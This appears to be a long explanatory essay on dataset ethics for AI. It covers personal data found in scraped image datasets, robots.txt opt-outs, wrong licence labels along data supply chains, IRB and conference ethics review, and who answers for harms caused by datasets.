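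To count résumés, the researchers searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,770 items, of which 3,634 images could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news report that matched the document in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. From this they estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people with a public presence online. Some of the documents gave a disability, a race or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

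The 168 résumés are about one item in 76,000, so a curator who checked a few thousand pictures by hand would probably have seen none. Looking at all 12.8 billion pictures for one second each would take about 400 years.

Hong and colleagues tested the blurring by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where the curators' software had found none. A manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of these, which suggests that 100 to 119 million pictures in the full dataset contain faces that the default settings leave unblurred. Most of these faces are very small, and many would be hard to recognise. The estimate may still be too low, because it excludes faces that both programs missed.

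CommonPool's curators intended the dataset for academic research and did not condone its use in deployed products, but the licence they chose allows commercial use. The licence covers only the table of image addresses and captions, because the curators do not own the pictures. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the pictures could no longer be downloaded, and in 19 per cent of those cases the website had blocked access. The table still includes the addresses and captions of the blocked pictures.

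People can ask to be removed from CommonPool through a search tool linked to its Hugging Face page, but they must first know that the dataset exists and suspect that they are in it. When a person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset built the same way, one of its creators responded that the website holding the pictures was responsible, since the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images". At the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

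### What websites have refused

Individuals had few ways to object, but many website operators began to do so in 2023. Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample contained the roughly 3,950 domains that supplied the most text, and another contained 10,000 domains drawn at random from those in all three datasets. The team used the Internet Archive to retrieve monthly copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. Trained annotators recorded the type of site for every domain in the first sample and for 2,000 in the random sample.

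In mid-2023, sites that completely barred at least one of the crawlers studied accounted for about 1 per cent of the text in the three datasets. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent within a year. News sites led the change, barring crawlers from nearly 45 per cent of their text in the sample of large sources. Terms of service placed some restriction on 45 to 55 per cent of all text, but most crawlers ignore these terms because they are written for people and lawyers.

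Operators also found it hard to express what they wanted. A robots.txt file names crawlers, so anyone who wants to keep a site out of all AI training has to list every company's crawler and add new ones as they appear. In C4's largest sources, operators barred OpenAI's crawler from 25.9 per cent of the text but Meta's from only 4.1 per cent. About 4.5 per cent of websites barred two crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not its actual crawler. Other operators barred all crawlers, including those of academic researchers and archives. Longpre and colleagues recommend a standard that would let operators state which uses they allow, such as search engines or non-commercial AI.

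These figures describe objections that often came years after crawlers had copied the text. C4, for instance, dates from April 2019, so a newspaper that changed its robots.txt file in 2023 did not affect the copy of its articles already in C4. The study measures how much website operators' wishes had changed by April 2024, but it cannot show how many developers have since complied.

### Missing and wrong licences

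Researchers who use existing datasets seldom deal with websites. They read the licence on the dataset's download page. In an earlier study, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the licence labels of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. All were for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. The work later appeared in a journal as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024).

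Annotators gathered every licence they could find for each dataset. They then looked for one that the creators had attached to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. If several applied, they used the strictest. Finally, they compared their results with the licence labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to code and datasets.

| Site | No licence given | Label agreed with the team's finding | Label too permissive |
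|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The annotators found licences for many of the unlabelled datasets, which reduced the share without one to about 31 per cent. The columns overlap because the team counted a blank label as too permissive when the creators had restricted use. The most serious errors concern the 432 datasets that the team classed as non-commercial or academic-only. Hugging Face listed 122 of them as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217, so users could see a restriction on only 93. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

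The team recorded the licences that creators stated, but creators who had copied text from the web may have had no right to license it. The team also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to develop competing models with its models' output, as a non-commercial licence. This classification is open to dispute because third parties who never accepted the terms may not be bound by them. Those terms accounted for 12.3 per cent of all the licences found.

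Licence labelling improved during the period studied. In most years before 2022, between half and four-fifths of the datasets had no licence, compared with 12 per cent of those from 2023. Restrictions also became more common. Of the 2023 datasets, 61 per cent were limited to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20 per cent in earlier years.

### How a restriction disappears

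A wrong label does more damage when people build new datasets from old ones. Suppose that the student in the portrait example had released the photographs correctly:

1. Many of the photographers allow only non-commercial use, so the student puts a non-commercial licence on the dataset.
2. Another laboratory picks out the 50,000 sharpest portraits, adds better labels and uploads the result. Its paper cites the student, but the laboratory leaves the licence field empty.
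3. A third team merges this derivative dataset with a dozen others and publishes the program that combined them under the MIT licence. The form on the hosting site has one licence field, and someone enters "MIT".
4. A start-up searches the site for datasets with permissive licences, finds the merged collection and trains a product on it.

Everyone in this chain may have acted in good faith. To discover the restriction, the start-up would have to read the third team's paper, identify the laboratory's dataset among the dozen, follow the citation to the student's page and read the licence there, and it would have to do the same for the other sources. Even then it would learn only what the photographers allowed, because none of the licences mentions the people in the pictures.

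Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built an AI agent at the Korean company LG to do this tracing. It reads a dataset's web page, looks for the licence terms and for every source or tool used to make the dataset, then repeats the search for each of those. The system scores each item on 14 criteria, such as permission to modify the data and the presence of personal information, from 1 (most risky) to 5 (safest). A dataset's overall score is

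R = Σ w<sub>c</sub> × min R<sub>c</sub>(d),

where w<sub>c</sub> is the weight of criterion c, and the minimum is the lowest score on that criterion among the dataset and all its direct and indirect sources. A dataset that scores 5 for permission to modify thus drops to 1 if it contains material from a source that forbids any modification.

The agent traced 3,612 datasets, including the 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Judged by their own licences alone, 2,852 looked fit for commercial use. When the agent also took their sources into account, only 605 of those (21 per cent) did. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chatbots, carries an MIT licence and scored well when judged alone. It fell to the lowest class because its makers had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and some of its sources go back to Common Crawl.

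That example also shows how much the result depends on the scoring. Kim and colleagues place Common Crawl in a class they consider unusable for any purpose, so every dataset that contains any of it fails. A lawyer in a country that permits text mining for research might well disagree. The 21 per cent figure is better evidence that labels don't show a dataset's sources than that four-fifths of these datasets are unlawful to sell.

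The tracing itself seems fairly reliable. On 216 test datasets, the agent's list of sources overlapped with a reference list by 81 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for trained lawyers working alone. The agent took under a minute and cost 29 cents per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost 207 dollars. An early mistake can still lead to others, because the agent uses its last answer to decide where to look for further sources.

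In July 2026 Jewitt and colleagues extended the question to models and the software that uses them. They followed 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub, and recorded the licence label at each step. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one step had no licence. For chains with a licence at every step, they checked whether the application had the same type of licence as the dataset. It did in 95.1 per cent of cases where the dataset's licence was permissive and 4.7 per cent where it was share-alike, and no type of licence with stronger conditions reached 7 per cent. The licence for the dataset Wukong100m forbids commercial use and adaptation, but none of the 89 models built on it carries either condition.

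A user of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model that turns sentences into numbers for search, sees a permissive Apache 2.0 licence on its page. But of the 21 training datasets its makers list, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. Of the applications studied, 1,656 use the model. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the study could not assess the rest. It also tracks licence labels rather than legal duties. Courts have not settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, so a developer who drops a dataset's conditions has not necessarily broken them.

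Developers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt et al., 2026) examines whether they include the licence text and notices that these licences require. An earlier audit that it cites found that more than 96 per cent of permissively labelled datasets and models lacked the full licence text.

### An opt-out for programmers and a dataset built on consent

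BigCode, an open research collaboration, offered programmers an opt-out from The Stack, a dataset of program code for training language models that write software. Programmers who find their work in it can ask BigCode to leave it out of later versions. Garasto cites the project as an example of opt-out governance and thinks such mechanisms can make data collection more transparent and accountable.

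Opt-outs work better for code than for photographs. Code is usually published under its author's account name, so authors can find their work and show that a removal request is genuine, whereas a photograph may not name the people in it. Opt-outs also require little work from the curator, who deals only with people who object and keeps everything else. Authors have to make the request themselves, and the code of those who never hear of The Stack stays in it. Like any later correction, a removal does not change older copies of the dataset or models already trained on it.

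BigCode also tried to keep some control after release, with less success. It published StarCoder, a model trained on The Stack, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Jewitt and colleagues found that 314 of 321 StarCoder-based applications with known licences had dropped those terms.

Sony AI obtained people's consent before using their images in FHIBE, a dataset for testing whether computer-vision models work equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares FHIBE with 27 earlier image datasets that researchers had used to test fairness. Most of these were scraped. Their creators had withdrawn seven of the 27, usually without giving a reason, and mentioned consent for only four. For two of those four, they did not explain how they had obtained it. The creators of a third, Dollar Street, did explain, but had not told people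 that AI development was a purpose. FHIBE's own developers made the comparison and had an interest in FHIBE looking good, but the criteria are simple enough for others to check.

FHIBE is a benchmark, so it can be far smaller than a training set. Recruiting people, informing them and keeping records costs money for each person, while scraping costs almost nothing per picture. Garasto notes that researchers often use participants for smaller datasets and scraping for training data, but gives Mozilla's Common Voice as an exception. Volunteers contribute recordings of their own speech to it, and it is large enough to train models. Reading sentences into a microphone asks little of volunteers, and nobody has yet gathered anything close to CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures from them.

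## Ethical review: what committees and conferences examine

In an ethical review, people who did not do the research examine it for harm to those it affects. A university committee could have reviewed the student's portrait dataset before collection began, and the conference that accepted the paper could have reviewed it later. Committees in the United States use a legal definition of a human subject that excludes most people in scraped datasets. Conferences apply broader codes, but their reviewers see a dataset only after someone has made it.

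### The Common Rule

US regulation of research on people grew out of scandals, most notably the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal agencies based the Common Rule on these principles in 1991 and substantially revised it in 2017. Under the rule, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

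The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so a company spending its own money is usually free of it. Within that scope, the definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US health department, amount to a series of questions:

1. Is the project research? It must be a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Journalism, biography and criminal investigations do not count.
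2. Is the information about a living individual? Records of the dead are outside the rule.
3. Does the investigator obtain the information by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, and then use, study or analyse it? An email exchange is enough for interaction. If the answer is yes, the person is a human subject.
4. If there was no contact, does the investigator obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information? This also makes the person a human subject. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or that what they disclosed would not become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or could readily find out.
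5. Does an exemption apply? Several cover low-risk work such as ordinary surveys. One covers the secondary use of identifiable private information that is publicly available. It also covers information that the investigator records without identifying anyone, provided the investigator does not contact or re-identify the people concerned.

Scraped data can therefore escape review at two points. Most of what people post openly is not private, so collecting it does not make them human subjects. If a page contains private information, such as a medical letter that someone else uploaded, the exemption for publicly available information can still apply.

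The student's project is research, and the rule expressly includes student investigators. The student never contacts the people pictured, so only the fourth question could make them human subjects. Many are identifiable, especially when a caption names them. Someone who posted a self-portrait on an open site could hardly expect it to stay private, but a woman whose friend uploaded a picture from a small party might have expected privacy. Her picture would still fall under the exemption, which extends to photographs of children. So the student probably didn't need IRB approval to collect the photographs, even with federal funding, unless the university had a stricter policy.

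The answer might change if the student trained a program to infer illnesses from named people's faces. The rule covers investigators who "generate" identifiable private information, and a diagnosis is private even if it is inferred from a public photograph. It is debatable whether the exemption for public sources would also cover the diagnosis.

It is also unclear who may decide that a project is exempt. Kaushik, Lipton and London, whose work on crowdworkers is discussed below, argue that researchers cannot declare their own projects exempt and must ask an IRB. But the rule's text requires IRB review only for certain exemptions, not including the one for public data.

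### Reusing a dataset that someone else collected

Another laboratory that downloads the portraits from a public platform can rely on the same exemption. If the dataset were private but stripped of identifying details, the laboratory's work would not count as human-subjects research. Only identifiable data from a restricted source, such as a hospital's records, is likely to need review. Researchers can then ask an IRB to waive consent, or they can rely on broad consent, in which people agree in advance to future research described in general terms. The company in the example needs neither a waiver nor broad consent, because it is building a product with its own money.

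Whether an ethics committee reviews an experiment can depend on when a university researcher joins it. In an experiment made public in 2014, Facebook altered the emotional tone of the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people. A social scientist at Cornell University helped analyse the results. According to the editor of the journal that published the study, Cornell's IRB approved the scientist's role because the data already existed when Facebook invited the scientist to collaborate. Facebook did not appear to have sought independent review of the experiment itself, and the Common Rule did not require it to.

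In *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes concerns that AI makes it easier to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years. The service also asks whether current protections are adequate when researchers reuse private information to develop AI, and leaves the question to Congress.

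### Committees in Britain and the European Union

Outside the United States, the equivalent bodies are usually called research ethics committees. British universities write their own review policies, partly to satisfy funders, and a separate national system reviews research on National Health Service patients. Applicants to the European Union's main research programme must declare any use of personal data, including data that others collected earlier. The GDPR covers even openly posted portraits, so a European committee has more reason to ask about scraping them.

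The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that ethics committees have traditionally considered only research on human subjects. Many current guidelines also exempt work on public or repurposed datasets, which includes much AI research.

### Harms that the rule misses

The exemption for public data rests on the idea that using information anyone can already see adds little risk. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research*, argue that this is no longer true. In their view, the rule ties risk to the kind of data and how researchers obtained it, when much of the danger lies in what researchers do with it afterwards. Combining several harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive.

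Metcalf and Crawford's clearest example is a 2013 release of records of 173 million New York taxi rides. The city's taxi commission had disguised the drivers' medallion numbers, but so poorly that others soon recovered them. People could then work out drivers' annual incomes and infer where they lived. One analyst combined the records with celebrity blogs to follow well-known actors' journeys, and also predicted the home addresses of people who visited strip clubs. Another guessed which drivers were devout Muslims from when they stopped work. Metcalf and Crawford concede that better disguised numbers would have made re-identification much harder. That would have protected the drivers better than the passengers, who could be identified from the times and places of their journeys.

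In another case, researchers tried to identify the anonymous artist Banksy with a technique that police use on serial crimes. They compared the locations of the artworks with addresses linked to a man a newspaper had named as Banksy and to the man's wife. They named him in the published article and said they had respected his privacy by using only public data. They also reported that an ethics board had reviewed the study. If a board did review it, sending more projects to committees would not help much as long as committees accept "the data was public" as a sufficient answer.

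Metcalf and Crawford add that the rule covers only harm to individuals. One group of researchers matched a financial institution's records with Twitter profiles in Brazil and found that people with similar access to credit clustered together socially. A lender could use this finding to judge applicants by their friends, including applicants who were never in the dataset. Metcalf and Crawford acknowledge that the same research could help detect discrimination, but nobody has to weigh this benefit against the harm. Under the rule, IRBs should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. A committee reviewing the portrait dataset would have had little basis for asking whether someone might use it for surveillance.

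Their article addresses a draft of the revised rule that would have excluded most research on public datasets. The final version exempted this research instead. The change makes little difference to someone scraping photographs, because this exemption does not require an IRB to review the project.

Srikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, identify another group that IRBs leave out: data workers, such as annotators.

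### When crowdworkers are human subjects

Unlike the people pictured, the crowdworkers who labelled the portraits dealt directly with the student and supplied information used in the research. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that such workers' status as human subjects depends on whether the research uses information about them or merely information from them.

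Workers are clearly human subjects when a study's findings concern them. In one study, one group of workers wrote ordinary questions about a passage, while another earned a bonus for each question that a language model got wrong. The researchers then compared how the two groups behaved. When workers mark the nouns and verbs in a text, by contrast, the researchers want to learn about the text rather than the workers.

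For the second kind of work, Kaushik and colleagues argue that a task should be classified the same way whoever performs it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and they are plainly not experimenting on themselves when they do, so crowdworkers doing the same task are not human subjects either. Moreover, if supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one. They conclude that these crowdworkers are best seen as extra members of the team.

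An earlier paper by Shmueli and colleagues disagrees, suggesting that all crowdwork in machine learning is human-subjects research. University policies also conflict. Loyola University's policy covers any project that interacts with participants and publishes the data, whereas Whittier College's may leave out interviews about things or policies. The symmetry argument seems sound as a reading of the definition, but it leaves workers dependent on employment law, which often gives little protection to people paid by the task. Kaushik and colleagues want labour rules to protect these workers, but think that stretching the definition of a human subject is the wrong way to achieve this.

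Their distinction also leaves a loophole. Suppose the student releases the portrait labels with a code number for each worker, and a second team downloads them to study which workers tend to see anger in dark-skinned faces. The student did not analyse the workers, and the second team neither met them nor knows their names, so perhaps neither project needs review, although a single team doing both would have needed it. In a similar real case, Geva and colleagues used published datasets with anonymous worker codes to train models to predict which worker had written a text.

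Removing workers' names protects them from some later uses of the data, but it doesn't show whether the first team treated them decently. Their treatment matters more for some tasks, such as provoking a chatbot into giving unsafe responses, which crowdworkers had to do in one project.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that collecting and publishing data about people would count even without analysis. One team could still split its work into two private studies, so they also suggest that IRBs judge a series of related studies together. They acknowledge that machine-learning researchers often choose their questions only after they have the data.

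Researchers rarely report whether their work needed or received ethical review. Shmueli and colleagues examined 703 papers that used crowdsourcing, published at the leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14, about 2 per cent, mentioned IRB review or an exemption. Many of the other 689 may not have needed either, and some researchers may have obtained approval without saying so, but readers cannot tell from these papers whether anyone considered the need for review.

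### How conferences review ethics

Conferences began to fill part of this gap around 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, piloted an ethics review. According to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), the ordinary reviewers now judge each paper's technical merit with the conference's code of ethics in mind and flag any paper that raises concerns. Ethics reviewers then read up to five flagged papers each, describe the risks, and recommend changes for the authors to make.

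The programme committee, made up of the ordinary reviewers and the chairs above them, decides whether to reject a paper. Ethics reviewers cannot. The committee may take their reviews into account and reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but it rarely does. The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to release the review. Dataset papers go through the same process in NeurIPS' Evaluations and Datasets track, which also requires machine-readable metadata.

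The NeurIPS code covers much that the Common Rule leaves out. Its data rules apply to both public and internal datasets. Authors should expose as little personal information as possible, and anyone creating a dataset about real people should ask for their explicit consent or explain why that was not possible. Authors must not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. They must pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where the work is done. Under these rules, the student would have had to justify collecting 200,000 portraits without asking anyone, and to work out whether a few cents per image met the minimum rate.

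Under the code, authors who interact directly with people in their research should follow their institution's procedure. If there is none, they may arrange an equivalent check, for instance by colleagues. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that the conference does not insist on an IRB because researchers have far less access to one in some countries than in others.

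Other conferences differ mainly in how they handle a flag. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a written justification for every flag in ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language-processing conferences. Ethics chairs then decide whether the paper needs a full ethics review. The system's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This makes the standard easier to apply, but a practice that everyone follows, such as scraping without consent, could pass just because it is common. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the programme chairs examine each flagged paper and may then bring in further reviewers.

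Reviewers can also judge only what authors tell them. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) found that two other large machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, required no checklist or datasheet with dataset papers. It also found no such requirement at the major computer-vision conferences, although work presented there often involves faces and bodies.

### What the reviewers flag and find

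Figures NeurIPS has published for several years show that dataset papers receive far more flags than other papers. The 2021 row comes from Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, and the rest from a later NeurIPS report (2023).

| Year and track | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
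| 2022, main track | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2022, datasets track | 447 | 112 | 25.1% |
| 2023, main track | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |
| 2023, datasets track | 976 | 107 | 11.0% |

The 2023 chairs interpreted the fall in flagging in the datasets track as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the number of dataset papers had more than doubled, and overstretched or newly recruited reviewers may have flagged less. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent, since Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the 2022 review, had reported 81 flagged dataset papers for that year instead of 112.

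Of those 81 flagged papers, 50 had no apparent ethical issue. The ethics chairs rated the problems in the other 31 as minor in two cases, serious in 25 and severe in four, and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the severe cases. The concerns included consent, privacy, anonymity, biometric data, storage and web scraping, and the reviewers often asked for better documentation.

In the main track in 2021, the most frequent flags were for harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). Bengio and colleagues also list recurring problems with data. Some authors had collected information about people with no regard for consent, or said nothing about annotators' working conditions. Others had skipped IRB review for work that clearly involved human subjects, or had used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

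The consequences were mild. The chairs accepted eight papers on the condition that they be changed, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The datasets track, which was new that year, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. As part of a wider experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they also disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in about 26 per cent of cases, and both saw no issue in about 35 per cent. Late in the process, the chairs searched all submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for topics such as face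 generation, and found papers that nobody had flagged.

### Stanford's review before funding

Conferences review datasets after the data has been collected and the workers paid. Stanford University tried moving the review to the start of research. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must complete its Ethics and Society Review before they can receive the money. Luccioni and colleagues describe NeurIPS as an impetus for internal reviews at several institutions, including Stanford.

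Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, including to particular groups within it, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from different disciplines reads the statement and may send it back with questions, and the panel and applicants revise it together. The panel considers the wider effects that IRBs set aside under the Common Rule, while the IRB still handles risks to human subjects.

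In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped to create the scheme, reported on its first year, during which it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve a range of affected people, possible misuse, and who was represented in datasets. All the researchers surveyed were willing to submit future projects, and 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced their project's design. Because there were so few respondents, the confidence interval for the second figure was wide, from 37 to 77 per cent. The survey measured researchers' opinions of the process, so it cannot show whether their projects did less harm.

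### Objections to ethical review

Researchers have long complained that committees do not understand their work. IRBs developed around medical and psychological experiments, and Metcalf and Crawford describe mutual confusion between the boards and data scientists. The rule allows a board to invite outside specialists, although they cannot vote. Conferences can recruit reviewers more widely, but do not always find them in the right fields. Of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, 92 had expertise in bias and fairness and only 13 in legal compliance, an area for which 28 papers were flagged. More experts might not agree with one another either, since the existing reviewers were often split.

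The timing of conference review is a more serious weakness, though a late review can still influence how a dataset is released. Ethics reviewers have recommended that authors restrict a dataset's distribution, document it better or run their experiments on a different one. None of this helps if people have already downloaded the dataset. Earlier review also has gaps. Stanford's scheme depends on researchers needing a grant, and a student who scrapes data may not need one. Reviewers also cannot tell from a proposal what scraping will collect, such as the résumés and passports later found in CommonPool, so a large scraped dataset would need a second review after collection and before release.

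Others object that review delays harmless or even valuable work. Metcalf and Crawford recount a study in which hospitals required doctors to follow a short checklist when inserting catheters. The checklist saved an estimated 1,500 lives in 18 months, yet the researchers faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner. Social scientists have warned that a strict consent requirement would prevent studies of racial discrimination by landlords, because the landlords would have to agree to be investigated. Metcalf and Crawford accept that medical rules fit data science badly, but argue that researchers need some form of enforceable review if the public is to trust them to regulate themselves.

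A conference's ethics review of a dataset paper usually takes little work, since a few people read the paper and the authors answer their comments. Mistaken flags do take up reviewers' time, though, and ACL Rolling Review warns that too many of them may hold back worthwhile research. Reviewers may also flag papers because they dislike them. At NeurIPS in 2021, 16 per cent of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6 per cent of all submissions, and some reviewers had flagged papers merely because the results were badly presented. Bengio and colleagues recommend better guidance for reviewers and an initial automatic search for common problems. Such a search would reliably catch the name of a withdrawn dataset, but a person would still need to ask where the faces in a new collection of portraits came from.

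## Responsibility: who answers for a dataset's ethics

Ethics reviewers can ask for changes to a dataset, but they do not have to answer for it once people use it. Suppose the portrait dataset passed its review, and the company used it to build a program that websites use to estimate ages and keep out minors. The crowdworkers had underestimated the ages of people in one ethnic group, so the program locks a 26-year-old man from that group out of an account. A woman also finds that strangers have been downloading her portrait. Both want to know who is responsible, which can mean at least four things.

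### Four meanings of responsibility

People are causally responsible for a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. The causes of the lockout include the crowdworkers who guessed the man's age group wrongly, the student who wrote their instructions, and the engineers who did not test the program properly. But a person can be a cause without being at fault. A crowdworker who had a few seconds and a blurry picture may have done exactly what the student asked.

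A duty can also come with a role. The student's supervisor has a duty to oversee the project even if they never open a file, and they can neglect that duty without causing harm.

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone entitled to ask. Hutchinson and colleagues divide it into three phases: an actor provides information, a forum such as a committee or a court discusses it and asks for more, and the forum imposes consequences. A student who publishes every detail of a dataset has completed only the first phase if nobody is entitled to demand a reply. Hutchinson and colleagues also draw on a philosophical distinction between judging people's character, their regard for others and their reasons for a decision. They say little about character, but want dataset creators to record how they considered other people and why they made their decisions.

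Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make someone pay, or make them stop or change what they are doing. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. The EU's AI Act spreads duties among several parties and treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider. Both laws deal mainly with products and systems, so they would apply more easily to the company than to a student who gave away a collection of photographs.

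People arguing about datasets often switch from one meaning of "responsibility" to another. Even if a creator shows that no court would order compensation, the woman may still be owed an explanation. Proof that the student's labels contributed to the lockout does not settle who should compensate the man.

### Creators

The usual argument for holding creators responsible is that they control what a dataset contains, and whoever controls a thing answers for it. The argument fits the woman's complaint well, because the student decided to copy her portrait and publish it without asking her. It fits the man's less well, because the company decided to rely on labels that a student had bought for research.

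Creators object that they cannot foresee or stop what others do with their data. The curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed often could not find out who their users were, and nobody can enforce a usage policy against unknown users. The curators looked for citations in academic papers, but one said it was hard to tell papers that used the data from papers that only cited the idea behind it.

Dataset creators choose the access terms. A student who released 200,000 portraits labelled with ages for anyone to download, for example, could instead have given them only to researchers who applied and signed an agreement, or published the findings and kept the photographs private. A creator who lets anyone download a dataset has chosen not to know who uses it. Access terms do not guarantee control, since licence conditions often disappear as people copy and combine datasets, and restrictions also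 keep out auditors and poorer laboratories. But a creator need not predict every use to be answerable for obvious ones, and commercial age estimation is an obvious use for the student's portraits.

Making creators solely responsible also puts most of the burden on the few who already care about fairness. Some of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees collected only royalty-free or openly licensed pictures, or stored web addresses instead of the pictures, which left them with broken links. One consulted an intellectual property lawyer. Another worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy law ruled out its release. Because careless creators had none of these worries, an unenforced rule would mostly discourage the careful ones.

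### Users

Someone has to build a product from a dataset before it can lock anyone out of an account. The builder knows what the product is for, can test it and usually profits from it. On this argument, the company is responsible to the man who was locked out, because it could have tested the program on people of known age from every group it expected to serve. It is less responsible in the woman's case because her portrait was already public before the company became involved, though the company did add a use she had not agreed to.

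Users reply that they inherit problems they cannot see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons for this in AI supply chains. Suppliers withhold what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons. They may also be unaware of risks they have created. And some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers are combined. The paper proposes keeping the regulated user as the party mainly responsible, but allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

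These criteria can make different parties responsible. The student contributed the faulty labels and knew how cheaply the crowdworkers had produced them. The company controlled the product and had the best chance to prevent the lockout. Even if the student never recorded who the crowdworkers were, the company could have discovered the error by testing, though not its origin. That seems enough to make the company answer first, since it only needed to find the error to prevent the lockout.

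### Hosts and conferences

A platform that hosts a dataset can remove photographs from the page where most people find them, even though it did not choose them. Someone who can end a continuing harm with little effort should do so, which makes the platform a better place for the woman to take her complaint than a student who has changed jobs. Removing the photographs does not help the man, whose trouble comes from the company's finished program.

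A platform with hundreds of thousands of datasets cannot inspect each one before it goes online, so its duty would reasonably begin when someone reports a problem. Datasets that list the web addresses of pictures complicate this, because the websites hosting the pictures may not know the list exists. Assigning responsibility to the "publisher" does not resolve this, because annotators disagree about whom the word refers to.

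Conferences give a dataset readers and its creator a publication, so they are partly responsible for the spread of the practices they reward. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), a university researcher said that conference audiences usually wanted to see results and did not ask what ethical steps the researcher had taken.

Reviewers can at least check a paper's claims against its own account of the work, even though a conference does not collect the data and creators can put a rejected dataset online anyway. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. The documentation for some described content as written by native speakers, although the method sections showed that it was machine-translated from English. Onuoha and colleagues address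 recommendations to publication venues as well as to dataset creators and model providers. In the portrait example, the conference could have asked how the student knew that the age labels were right. If it never asked, it would share some responsibility for the man's trouble.

### Employers and funders

Universities and project funders should answer for a dataset's ethics because they benefit from the work and set its conditions. A university gains reputation from its researchers' datasets, has lawyers and money, and is still there after the doctoral students leave. A university might object that it cannot supervise everything its students download, and a funder might object that it did not choose any of the photographs.

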